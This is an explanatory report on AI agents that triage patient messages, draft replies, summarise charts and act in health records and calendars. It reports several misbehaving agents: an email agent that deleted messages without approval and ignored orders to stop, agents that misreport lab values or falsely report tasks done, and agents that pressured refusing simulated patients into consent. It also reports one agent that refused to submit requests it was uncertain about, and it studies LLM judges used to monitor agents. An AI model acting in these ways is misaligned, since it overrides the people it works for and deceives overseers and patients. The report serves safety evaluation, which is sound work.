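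Finally, the clinic should compare errors across groups of patients, for instance by language, race, age and insurance. Kim and colleagues did not do this for Sentinel. A clinic would need about 900 urgent messages from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 15 and 20 percent under-triage. If 8 percent of messages are urgent, clinicians would have to label more than 11,000 messages per group to find that many. Small clinics would have to pool their results or rely on comparing results for the same message written in different styles.

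## How the agent prompts the clinician, and why errors pass review

After an agent finds an urgent message and places it near the top of the queue, a person still has to act on it. Much then depends on what the agent shows the clinician, who may ignore a correct prompt or believe a wrong one.

### Alerts, summaries and drafted replies

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis writes, "Can you suggest something for a sore throat? I've had it for four days." She takes methotrexate, a drug that can stop the bone marrow from making enough white blood cells, so her sore throat could be the start of a serious infection. She may need a blood test the same day.

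The shortest prompt is an alert, such as "Sore throat, 4 days: review today." The timing is right, but the alert gives no reason, and a nurse who has already seen six sore throats that morning may well put off the review. The alert would also look the same whether the agent had read the whole chart or only the message.

A summary gives the nurse more information: "58-year-old woman, rheumatoid arthritis, stable at last visit, no known allergies. Sore throat for four days." All of this is true, but it leaves out her methotrexate, and nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

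A drafted reply goes further because it contains a decision. If the draft recommends rest, fluids and lozenges, the agent has already treated the sore throat as minor, and the nurse sees a polite, finished answer. A doctor writing the reply from scratch might have asked about fever or mouth ulcers, but nothing in the draft shows the nurse that anyone should have asked.

### Ignoring the agent

When clinicians ignore prompts, people usually blame alert fatigue, the result of too many unimportant alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found 22 systematic reviews with figures on electronic alerts for physicians. Only one offered a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or don't act on. Only three reported how often the overrides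 were appropriate.

An override rate means little without that last figure. In the earlier example of an inbox where 1 percent of messages are urgent, the agent flagged 107 messages, of which eight were urgent. A nurse with perfect judgement would override the other 99 flags, or 93 percent.

Ray and colleagues also describe a study of prescribing alerts. In it, clinicians wrongly overrode warnings about drug interactions more often than other warnings, although interaction warnings did not have the highest override rate overall. They argue that fatigue would make clinicians dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, the clinic should make the severity clearer, and sending fewer warnings could be dangerous.

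One proposed measure of alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it would suit an inbox agent, since a clinic could start recording responses on the first day. Someone would have to review a sample of alerts regularly and decide which ones deserved action.

In a large trial in Kenya, clinicians often did not fully follow good advice from a language model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a model built into the patient record. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The model raised a red alert when it classified an officer's entry as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000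 of these alerts and rated the advice in 92 percent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases of full compliance, the panel would still have considered 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified. In the trial, treatment failure within 14 days occurred in 2.2 percent of patients with the model and 2.0 percent without it, which was not a significant difference (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven use of the tool may have hidden some benefit.

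The figures don't show whether the officers had responded better at first, so we can't tell whether this is alert fatigue. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of the same network of clinics, found that some clinicians bypassed the tool because they were confident in their own judgement. Sending them fewer alerts would not remove that reason for bypassing it.

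### Believing the agent

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

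Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are a poor estimate of harm in practice, because a clinic is unlikely to keep a product that is wrong 30 percent of the time. The early run of correct suggestions is more realistic, because any good agent will build up the same trust in its first few weeks.

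In an inbox, automation bias can also affect messages that the agent doesn't flag. A nurse who has learned that flagged messages are usually urgent may assume that the rest are safe and skim them. This makes it hard to fix both alarm fatigue and automation bias by changing the threshold for flagging. Fewer false alarms should reduce fatigue, but they also give staff more reason to assume that unflagged messages are safe.

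The best test of automation bias with patient messages is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent called them safe to use.

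epocrates adds that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, while 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts went out with no edits at all. So for each of these drafts, at least four physicians changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would therefore be overestimating its safety.

Not every study finds that clinicians copy the AI's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that gave some specialists a chatbot. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the AI's text. The result is reassuring, but the notes would look just as similar if the physicians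 had ignored the chatbot, or if it had suggested what they would have written anyway.

### Do drafted replies save time?

Several hospitals have tried AI-drafted replies in daily practice. In an early pilot at Stanford Health Care in 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20 percent of their available drafts over five weeks and spent no less time on their replies. They reported feeling less burdened and less exhausted, but fewer than half completed both surveys and the pilot had no comparison group.

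The rate of draft use was almost the same at NYU Langone Health. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts overall, and the rate rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, or 7 percent less with a draft.

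That saving is 24 seconds per reply, and the clinicians chose which drafts to use. They may well have used drafts for the easier messages, which would have been quicker to answer anyway.

The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. The 19.4 percent probably refers to the messages that did get a reply. If so, clinicians used about four of every 100 drafts, which saved them roughly a minute and a half in total. Looking at each of the other 96 for one second would cancel that saving. The researchers sensibly suggest drafting replies only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

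Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't time any physicians. They collected 146,000 primary care conversations, used 144,000 of them as training data, and tested models on 700 cases drawn or adapted from the rest.

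For each test case, software compared the model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written. It combined two measures into one score: how much of the draft the clinician could keep, and how much of the clinician's reply the draft already contained. The best commercial configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26. The clinician would have had to delete about 80 percent of its text and add the 57 percent of their own reply that was missing. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26 percent reduction in editing.

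That result comes from 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real ones, three smaller models that a hospital could run itself averaged only 0.09 to 0.14, depending on how the researchers adapted them. But when the researchers scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another clinician, it got only 0.24. The score therefore measures how closely a draft matches one person's choices, so a safe draft can score badly.

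The paper's findings on content are more useful for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies and about medication in 30 percent, while models without special adaptation did so in 2 and 5 percent of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, compared with 34 percent of clinicians' replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who wrote about persistent nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

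A reviewer could easily approve that draft, because the dietary advice is reasonable in itself. Training the models on examples of better replies raised the share of drafts that included questions about symptoms to 29 percent, so developers can at least partly correct the fault.

Drafts that clinicians prefer aren't necessarily much more accurate. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed systems to those from Epic's tool, and expected the preferred drafts to need less editing. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

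*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports similarly low use and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work. In the real-world pilots, nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. This is worrying because Biro and colleagues found that physicians often sent faulty drafts unchanged.

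### What summaries leave out

In summaries, omissions may be a bigger problem than hallucinations, the made-up statements that public discussion of AI errors concentrates on. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

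False statements can still be dangerous. One summary in that study described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had "moderate", which could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment. But a reader who doubts "severe" knows what to look up, and one heart scan can confirm or correct it.

An omission is hard to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong. To notice that methotrexate is missing, the nurse must already suspect that the patient takes something relevant, or else read the medication list, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The nurse also can't tell from a short summary whether the chart contained little of importance or the agent left most of it out.

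Research on AI scribes, which write up consultations from recordings, suggests that omissions are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms patients had reported. Omitting symptoms is especially serious for triage.

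The evidence that omissions are hard to detect is stronger for software than for people. Fox and colleagues tested language models as checkers and found them near chance at detecting omissions but much better at detecting added or altered facts. They also note that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. If this was the simulation with drafted replies, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, even though they had only a short message and a draft to compare. Finding one missing drug in years of chart notes should be considerably harder, though these studies didn't test it.

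People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it omitted less. One AI summary made a believable mistake, attributing an increase in a diabetes drug to worsening blood sugar. In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

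Low error rates can be misleading too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation that found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 20-sentence summary would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

Errors can also pass from one document to the next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added synthetic AI-written notes to old hospital records and asked language models to summarise them. Some of the notes mentioned unsupported diagnoses, only as possibilities, and these reappeared in the summaries. An inbox agent that reads a scribe's notes could therefore repeat a diagnosis that no clinician ever made. The experiment used artificial notes, so it can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

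### Does human review make the system safe?

Having a clinician check an agent's work, known as keeping a "human in the loop", prevents some harmful errors from reaching patients. If 30 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers catch a third of these, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 20 still reach patients. Vendors and hospitals often describe an agent as safe because of this review, but a hospital would be badly wrong to assume that review catches nearly everything.

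The simulation can't show whether those 20 are more or fewer than the physicians would have made on their own, because every physician received drafts. Clinicians could therefore miss most of the agent's errors in review and patients could still be better off than before, if the agent makes few errors.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose an agent and a nurse, working separately, each misjudge 100 of 1,000 messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 messages, and comparing their answers would expose the other 180 or so mistakes. If they both misjudge the same vaguely worded messages, they could agree on all 100 mistakes and find none of them. Automation bias adds to these shared mistakes, because a nurse who sees the agent's answer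 first is no longer judging separately.

Review works best when the reviewer knows something the agent didn't, for example from having met the patient, or when the facts are easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A nurse can confirm a potassium level in seconds but might need half an hour to confirm "no relevant history".

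None of the experiments described here varied how much time reviewers had, but reading speed gives a rough minimum for a review. In Seegmiller and colleagues' sample of real portal conversations, patients' messages averaged 69 words and clinicians' replies 55. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading both takes about half a minute, and AI drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' replies. A nurse who approves 120 drafts an hour has 30 seconds for each, which leaves no time to open a chart. Hospitals could check their logs for approvals this fast, though a long pause doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading.

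### Designing better prompts

One remedy is to link every statement in a summary or draft to its source in the chart. A reader can then click on "severe" and find "moderate" in the scan report. This makes checking quicker, which should reduce automation bias if the difficulty of checking is one of its causes. A written explanation of the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

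Links to sources don't reveal omissions, and a linked note can itself be wrong. The agent should therefore mark sources that another AI system wrote, so that the reader knows a claim in them may not have come from a clinician.

The agent should also list what it didn't check. For the woman with the sore throat, a better prompt might read: "Sore throat for 4 days; takes methotrexate (link). Last white cell count 11 weeks ago (link). Fever and mouth ulcers: not mentioned. Hospital letters: not checked." The nurse could then see why the message is urgent and what to ask.

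Fixed headings for medication, allergies, recent tests and unread attachments would make such gaps visible, because readers can see and question an empty heading. Similarly, Fox and colleagues found that automated checkers detected more omissions when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each in the note, though the better version still flagged only 37 percent of the faulty notes. A fixed list can't cover everything. "Not checked" should appear only where it matters, or staff will learn to ignore that too.

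For high-risk messages, the clinic could withhold the agent's draft until the clinician has recorded a judgement. This would keep the clinician's judgement independent of the draft. It is one form of the "cognitive friction" in the AI Resident proposal by Zhuang, Zhai and colleagues. The evidence for it is mixed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people pause and question their first diagnosis, did not reduce errors among medical students.

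In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if physicians consult an AI before or after giving their own answer, using 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85 percent on written diagnostic cases, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, who scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 points.

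This is evidence against withholding every draft, but weaker evidence against withholding drafts for high-risk messages. The model working alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so relying on it usually helped. Withholding a draft is meant to protect patients in the rarer cases where the agent is wrong, and the trial included no planted errors to test whether it does.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that when physicians entered their answers first, the AI appeared to take them into account, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A clinic that withholds drafts should therefore have the agent record its rating before it receives the clinician's. Otherwise the two may agree because the agent has copied the clinician.

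Finally, a clinic can cap the number of alerts that interrupt each person during a shift. The agent would put less urgent flags in a list for staff to read at set times and save interruptions for messages that can't wait. But a strict cap of 20 could silence the twenty-first alert, even if it concerned a heart attack. The most urgent alerts should be exempt, and other alerts above the cap should go to a second clinician.

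A clinic that reaches its alert cap every day needs more staff or a more accurate agent. To choose the cap, it could use the measure Ray and colleagues propose and track how often clinicians respond appropriately as the number of alerts changes. If clinicians respond appropriately less often on shifts with more than 15 alerts, for example, and the mix of messages and staffing hasn't changed, a cap of 20 is too high.

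## Errors when the agent acts in the record or the calendar

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Yue wrote in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that this routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

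A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For an agent, this text includes its instructions, the emails it has opened and the commands it has run. When the text nears the limit, a summary replaces the older part, a process called compaction. A summary that is mostly about emails can easily omit a short instruction from the start of the session. An agent may get stuck or ask for help if it loses a fact, but it carries on if it loses a restriction, because nothing in the remaining text indicates that it should wait.

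Yue's attempts to stop the agent from her phone also failed. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, telling it a minute later not to do that, and at 6:03 ordering it in capitals to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she ended the program there, although it describes the deletion as attempted. The explanation about compaction is Yue's own. It fits the events but does not explain why the agent also ignored her later orders to stop.

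An agent that only sorts messages or writes drafts can mislead a clinician, but the message stays in the inbox and the clinician still has to act. An agent that can send or file messages, place orders, and book or cancel appointments changes the record itself. If it wrongly files a message as dealt with, the message leaves the queue, and the nurse who might have noticed the mistake never sees it.

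### How the same failure could reach a clinic

Yue's agent handled personal email, so the parallel to clinical work is an inference. Suppose a clinic tries an agent on a test inbox of 50 messages. The manager tells it to propose appointment changes and wait for a nurse to approve each one, and it does so for two weeks. The clinic then connects it to the live inbox, which holds 4,000 open messages. Partway through, the agent's working text reaches its length limit and is condensed into a summary that keeps the list of patients but drops the instruction to wait for approval.

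The agent next reads a message from a man who feels better after pneumonia, and it cancels his follow-up chest X-ray. His doctor had ordered the X-ray to check that the shadow on his lung was not a tumour. The scheduling software offers the free slot to the waiting list, and another patient takes it within minutes. That evening the nurse notices the cancellations on her phone and types "stop", but the agent carries on. It runs on a hospital server that she cannot access, so she has to find someone in IT who can.

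Most of these steps match Yue's account, but the clinic's mistake is harder to undo. Email services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, whereas the clinic can't take the slot back without cancelling on the second patient. However, hospitals normally control connected programs more tightly than people control software on a home computer, so a clinic has more chances to stop the sequence. The misleading trial is the step most likely to recur in a clinic. Testers can't learn what the agent does after compaction from an inbox too small to trigger it, however long the trial lasts.

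### Can software catch a wrong action?

A clinic could have a second program check what the agent does. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how well this works by planting known errors in an agent's runs. The tests used MedAgentBench, a simulated health record with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians, plus 15 added tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium. Two openly available models carried out the tasks. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and added some scripted ones, which gave 193 correct runs. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty runs by copying correct ones and putting one error in each copy.

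Six language models with 8 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) then judged whether each run was safe. The table gives the share of each type of error that the grader, the rule-based checker and a majority of the judges caught when the judges could see the whole run.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
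|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Action on the wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False report of completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
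| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The fourth type also includes runs in which the agent ordered nothing when the result called for treatment. The grader compares each run with a reference answer. A clinic would not have one for a new patient, so the grader's 91 percent cannot be used to estimate performance in practice.

To find out what the judges needed to see, Ghafouri measured how much more often they flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from:

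Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of correct runs flagged.

Judges given only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0, on a scale where a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that flags everything scores 0. They flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. They had no way to detect many of the errors, because a run with an error can produce the same final answer as a correct one. For example, an agent that skips a blood test before ordering potassium can end with exactly the same sentence as one that did the test.

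Judges who also saw the agent's commands did better, but they still flagged around 40 percent of correct runs. Also showing them what the record returned, such as laboratory values, raised Δ by a further 0.39 and cut false alarms to 7 percent. When judges saw everything, including the agent's reasoning, Δ was 0.75. Seeing the reasoning did not improve their performance overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because it made the wrong number look justified.

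In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge model let an error through even though its own explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the record. Despite being tuned for medicine, MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

The rule-based checker, a majority of the judges, or both caught 97 percent of the errors. The dozen or so they missed must all have been misreported values, about one in five of the 60 errors of that type. For each other type in the table, either the checker or the majority caught every case. If the record shows a potassium of 2.9 and the agent tells the nurse 3.9, the nurse may well decide that nothing needs doing.

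The 97 percent figure is probably optimistic. Ghafouri devised both the rules and the planted errors, so the rules may suit these errors better than the ones a working agent would make. The checker also helped select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them, and its false alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown. Ghafouri estimates that if 1 percent of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be genuine. At that error rate, a clinic whose agent did 1,000 tasks a day would investigate roughly 35 warnings a day to find eight or nine errors.

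The study has other limits. The record was simulated, the tasks were short, and each faulty run contained a single error. The judges were small open models, and larger commercial ones might do better. Rules, not clinicians, set the severity of each error, and only 12 errors reached the highest level. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripted, so the study provides little evidence about the errors agents themselves make when they prescribe.

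The unaltered runs offer some evidence of natural errors. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader had passed. In each, the agent was right not to place an order, but only by luck, because it had never looked at the laboratory result that justified the decision. A test that grades only the outcome would count these runs as successes.

### How often agents complete tasks in a health record

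On MedAgentBench, the early standard benchmark, the best of the original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70 percent of the 300 tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). That result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models do better and most of the tasks are single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order.

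Later tests are harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent had to search the chart, reach a decision, place orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 tool calls. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46 percent of the tasks but succeeded in all three attempts on only 28 percent.

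The agent failed more than half of its tasks, but those failures were not necessarily all dangerous, because each task had about seven checkpoints and the agent had to pass every one. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89 percent of the time, independently, would complete about 46 percent of tasks. The two strongest models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they left something out, such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

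Liu and colleagues found that when an agent failed to carry out an action, the most common reason was that it wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read the note would believe that the test was under way. The patients in Spokane whose orders vanished into the unknown queue were in the same position, although in their case a doctor had placed the order.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer administrative work across 20 simulated healthcare apps, with a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. The 75 tasks covered hospitals' requests for insurers to approve treatment, insurers' reviews of those requests, and nurses' contacts with patients who need continuing care. The agents could not edit or repeat a step after submitting it. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code program, completed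 28 percent of tasks, and 18.7 percent in all three attempts.

Chen and colleagues did not measure trained staff's completion rate on the tasks, so the 28 percent can't show how far agents trail people. That figure also depends on the grader. A Claude model judged the written work, and when another company's model regraded it, the best agent's score fell to 21.8 percent while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9 percent.

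The test most relevant to an inbox gave agents 25 tasks in one session. Two agents that had completed about 23 percent of the tasks when doing them one at a time now completed only 3.8 percent on average. GPT-5.5 compacted its working text four to six times in each session of insurance requests. Claude Opus 4.7 had room for much more text and never compacted it, but finished about as few cases. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. An agent that works through a whole inbox in one session can therefore lose track of which cases it has finished, even if it never compacts its text.

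*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reported a much more favourable result. In a simulated emergency department, its agent, MIRA, questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and prescribed treatment. It diagnosed 87.8 percent of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1 percent for four board-certified physicians using the same interface. In a separate test it admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, though a sample that small is also consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9 percent.

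A physician checked 468 prescriptions that MIRA had filled in for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions or allergy conflicts. But 11 had the wrong dose, eight the wrong unit and 15 the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. At that rate, a clinic that issued 100 prescriptions a day would get more than two wrong doses daily.

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains sharp objections to the first version of the paper. In that version, the agent was credited with 94.6 percent of patients' existing medications and the physicians with 5.1 percent, largely because a physician who wrote "Continue home meds" scored nothing. Four of the six physicians were still in training. Ferber and colleagues changed the scoring, recruited the board-certified group and added patients who could safely go home. One referee objected that MIRA ordered many more blood tests than the physicians,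 which could raise costs and lead to needless follow-up. The referee later accepted that the excess did not extend to scans.

The simulated patients also probably told a clearer story than a frightened person in an emergency department would, because their answers came from hospital summaries that doctors had written afterwards. All the cases came from one academic hospital, and the model may have seen them in training. The score was higher than in the other two benchmarks partly because the measure was easier, since a correct diagnosis is only one part of completing a case.

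The models in these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. The tests are changing too. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues for grading the safety of the process as well as the final output, and the skipped laboratory checks in Ghafouri's study support this argument. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, a preview of a simulated record from the group behind PhysicianBench, makes the agent use a screen, mouse and keyboard as a doctor does. This introduces errors that can go unseen when an agent sends commands directly to a database, such as leaving an order as an unsigned draft.

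### Errors in the calendar

Some booking errors can injure a patient, and these are hard to spot because the calendar looks normal afterwards. Most booking errors only waste time, so scheduling looks like the safest task to hand over. Researchers have studied it less than ordering, and none of Ghafouri's eight errors concerns an appointment.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, writes, "Feeling fine, so I won't need Thursday." Thursday's appointment is a blood test to check whether the dose is safe. The request is clear, and an agent that follows it will cancel the test. To avoid this, the agent has to look up why the clinic made the appointment and pass the request to a nurse if the reason still applies.

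An agent can also book a follow-up too late. A doctor starts a patient on a drug that can raise potassium and writes, "Repeat bloods and see me in one week." The agent books the doctor's next free appointment, which is in five weeks, and marks the request as complete. The calendar now shows a follow-up, so nobody checks again. Ordinary software can prevent this if every request has a latest acceptable date. When no slot is free by that date, the agent should leave the request open and alert a person.

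An agent that moves an appointment should book the new slot before it releases the old one. If it cancels first and then finds nothing suitable, the patient is left with no appointment. Appointments can also depend on each other. If a consultation is meant to review a scan, an agent that moves the consultation to Monday but leaves the scan on Wednesday wastes the consultation, because there are no results to discuss.

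Agents that contact patients may push too hard to complete a booking. In 337 of the failed runs in χ-Bench, a simulated patient refused a care programme, and the agent kept rephrasing or widening the offer until the patient agreed. This advanced the workflow, but consent obtained this way was worthless. A clinic that rewards an agent for filling appointments should expect similar behaviour, and could require the agent to record the first refusal and stop.

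Patients will increasingly have agents too. OpenAI's Dots can already send email unprompted, and a patient could reasonably ask one to find an earlier appointment. If 50 patients had agents that each sent a request every half hour, the clinic would receive 2,400 requests a day. Patients without an agent would probably get fewer of the early slots, even if they were sicker.

More seriously, the agent may leave out the symptom. A patient might tell it, "Get me in sooner, my chest has been tight," and the agent might ask the clinic only for the earliest available time. Even if the clinic's own agent read that message correctly, it would have no reason to mark it urgent. When an agent requests a cancellation, the clinic also can't be sure that the patient agreed to it.

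The only evidence here on two agents dealing with each other comes from Chen and colleagues, who had one agent request approval for treatment and another decide for the insurer. The requesting agent succeeded 30 percent of the time when tested alone, but none of the 23 tasks succeeded with both agents, mostly because the insurer's agent never reached a final medical decision. Booking an appointment is much simpler, so this result may not apply to it. Still, a clinic could ask patients' agents to identify themselves, limit how often they may make requests, and require patients to describe any symptoms in their own words. It could also text the patient before canceling an appointment.

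### Safeguards for an agent that acts

A clinic should not rely on an instruction to keep an agent from acting without approval. Yue's agent had been told to wait, but its connector still let it delete emails at any time. A clinic can instead give the agent a connector that can only submit proposals. Each proposal names the patient, the action and details such as the drug and dose, and a separate program carries it out once a clinician approves. The agent then can't act on its own even if it loses the instruction. The approval should apply only to that exact proposal, so that a nurse who approves 5 mg doesn't also authorise 50 mg.

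If an agent proposes 300 actions a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, a nurse spends 100 minutes a day on approvals, and at that speed will miss errors because of automation bias. A clinic can reduce the load by letting the agent act without approval, at first only where staff can easily undo the action, such as holding a slot or preparing an unsigned order. It can also make other actions reversible. For example, the agent could archive messages but never delete them, and the scheduling software could wait a few hours before giving away a cancelled slot. Staff still need to spot-check these actions, because they may not reverse a mistake in time.

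A fixed list of permitted actions also helps. One of MIRA's referees thought that an agent limited to listed drugs and tests is less likely to invent things. A list does rule out made-up drugs, but it would not have stopped any of the wrong codes in Ghafouri's study, because each was a valid code for something else.

To prevent an agent from acting on the wrong patient, a clinic can apply a rule its staff already know. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires at least two patient identifiers, such as name and date of birth. An agent should take the two from different sources, because if it copies both from the wrong chart, they will still match the order. Software should compare the order with the portal account that sent the message. When a mother writes from her own account about her son, the two will not match, and a person should decide whose chart to use.

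After every order, software should reread the record to confirm that the order is there, signed and on its way to the right department. An acknowledgement from the server is not enough, because the server in Ghafouri's tests acknowledged every order but saved none. This was harmless in a simulation but would be dangerous in a hospital.

Confirmation matters most when a connection fails halfway. If an agent sends a prescription and gets no answer, the prescription may or may not have gone through. Sending it again may give the patient two prescriptions, while giving up may leave the patient with none. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced tool failures into tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and the agents failed in 32 to 68 percent of these runs, depending on the model. Safe completion rose by 14 to 47 percentage points when a layer of software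 verified what the agent read and determined whether uncertain changes had taken effect. A clinic can also give each request a unique number so that the record system can detect and ignore repeats.

The χ-Bench results suggest starting a fresh session for each patient, which keeps the working text short and the cases separate. If a session must run long, the program should reinsert the clinic's standing rules word for word after every compaction. More rules are not always safer, though. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with part of the handbook available, sometimes kept verifying details and refused to submit a request when it was uncertain. An agent that can't finish a task should hand it to a named person, because a request it abandons without telling anyone may wait as long as one it never received.

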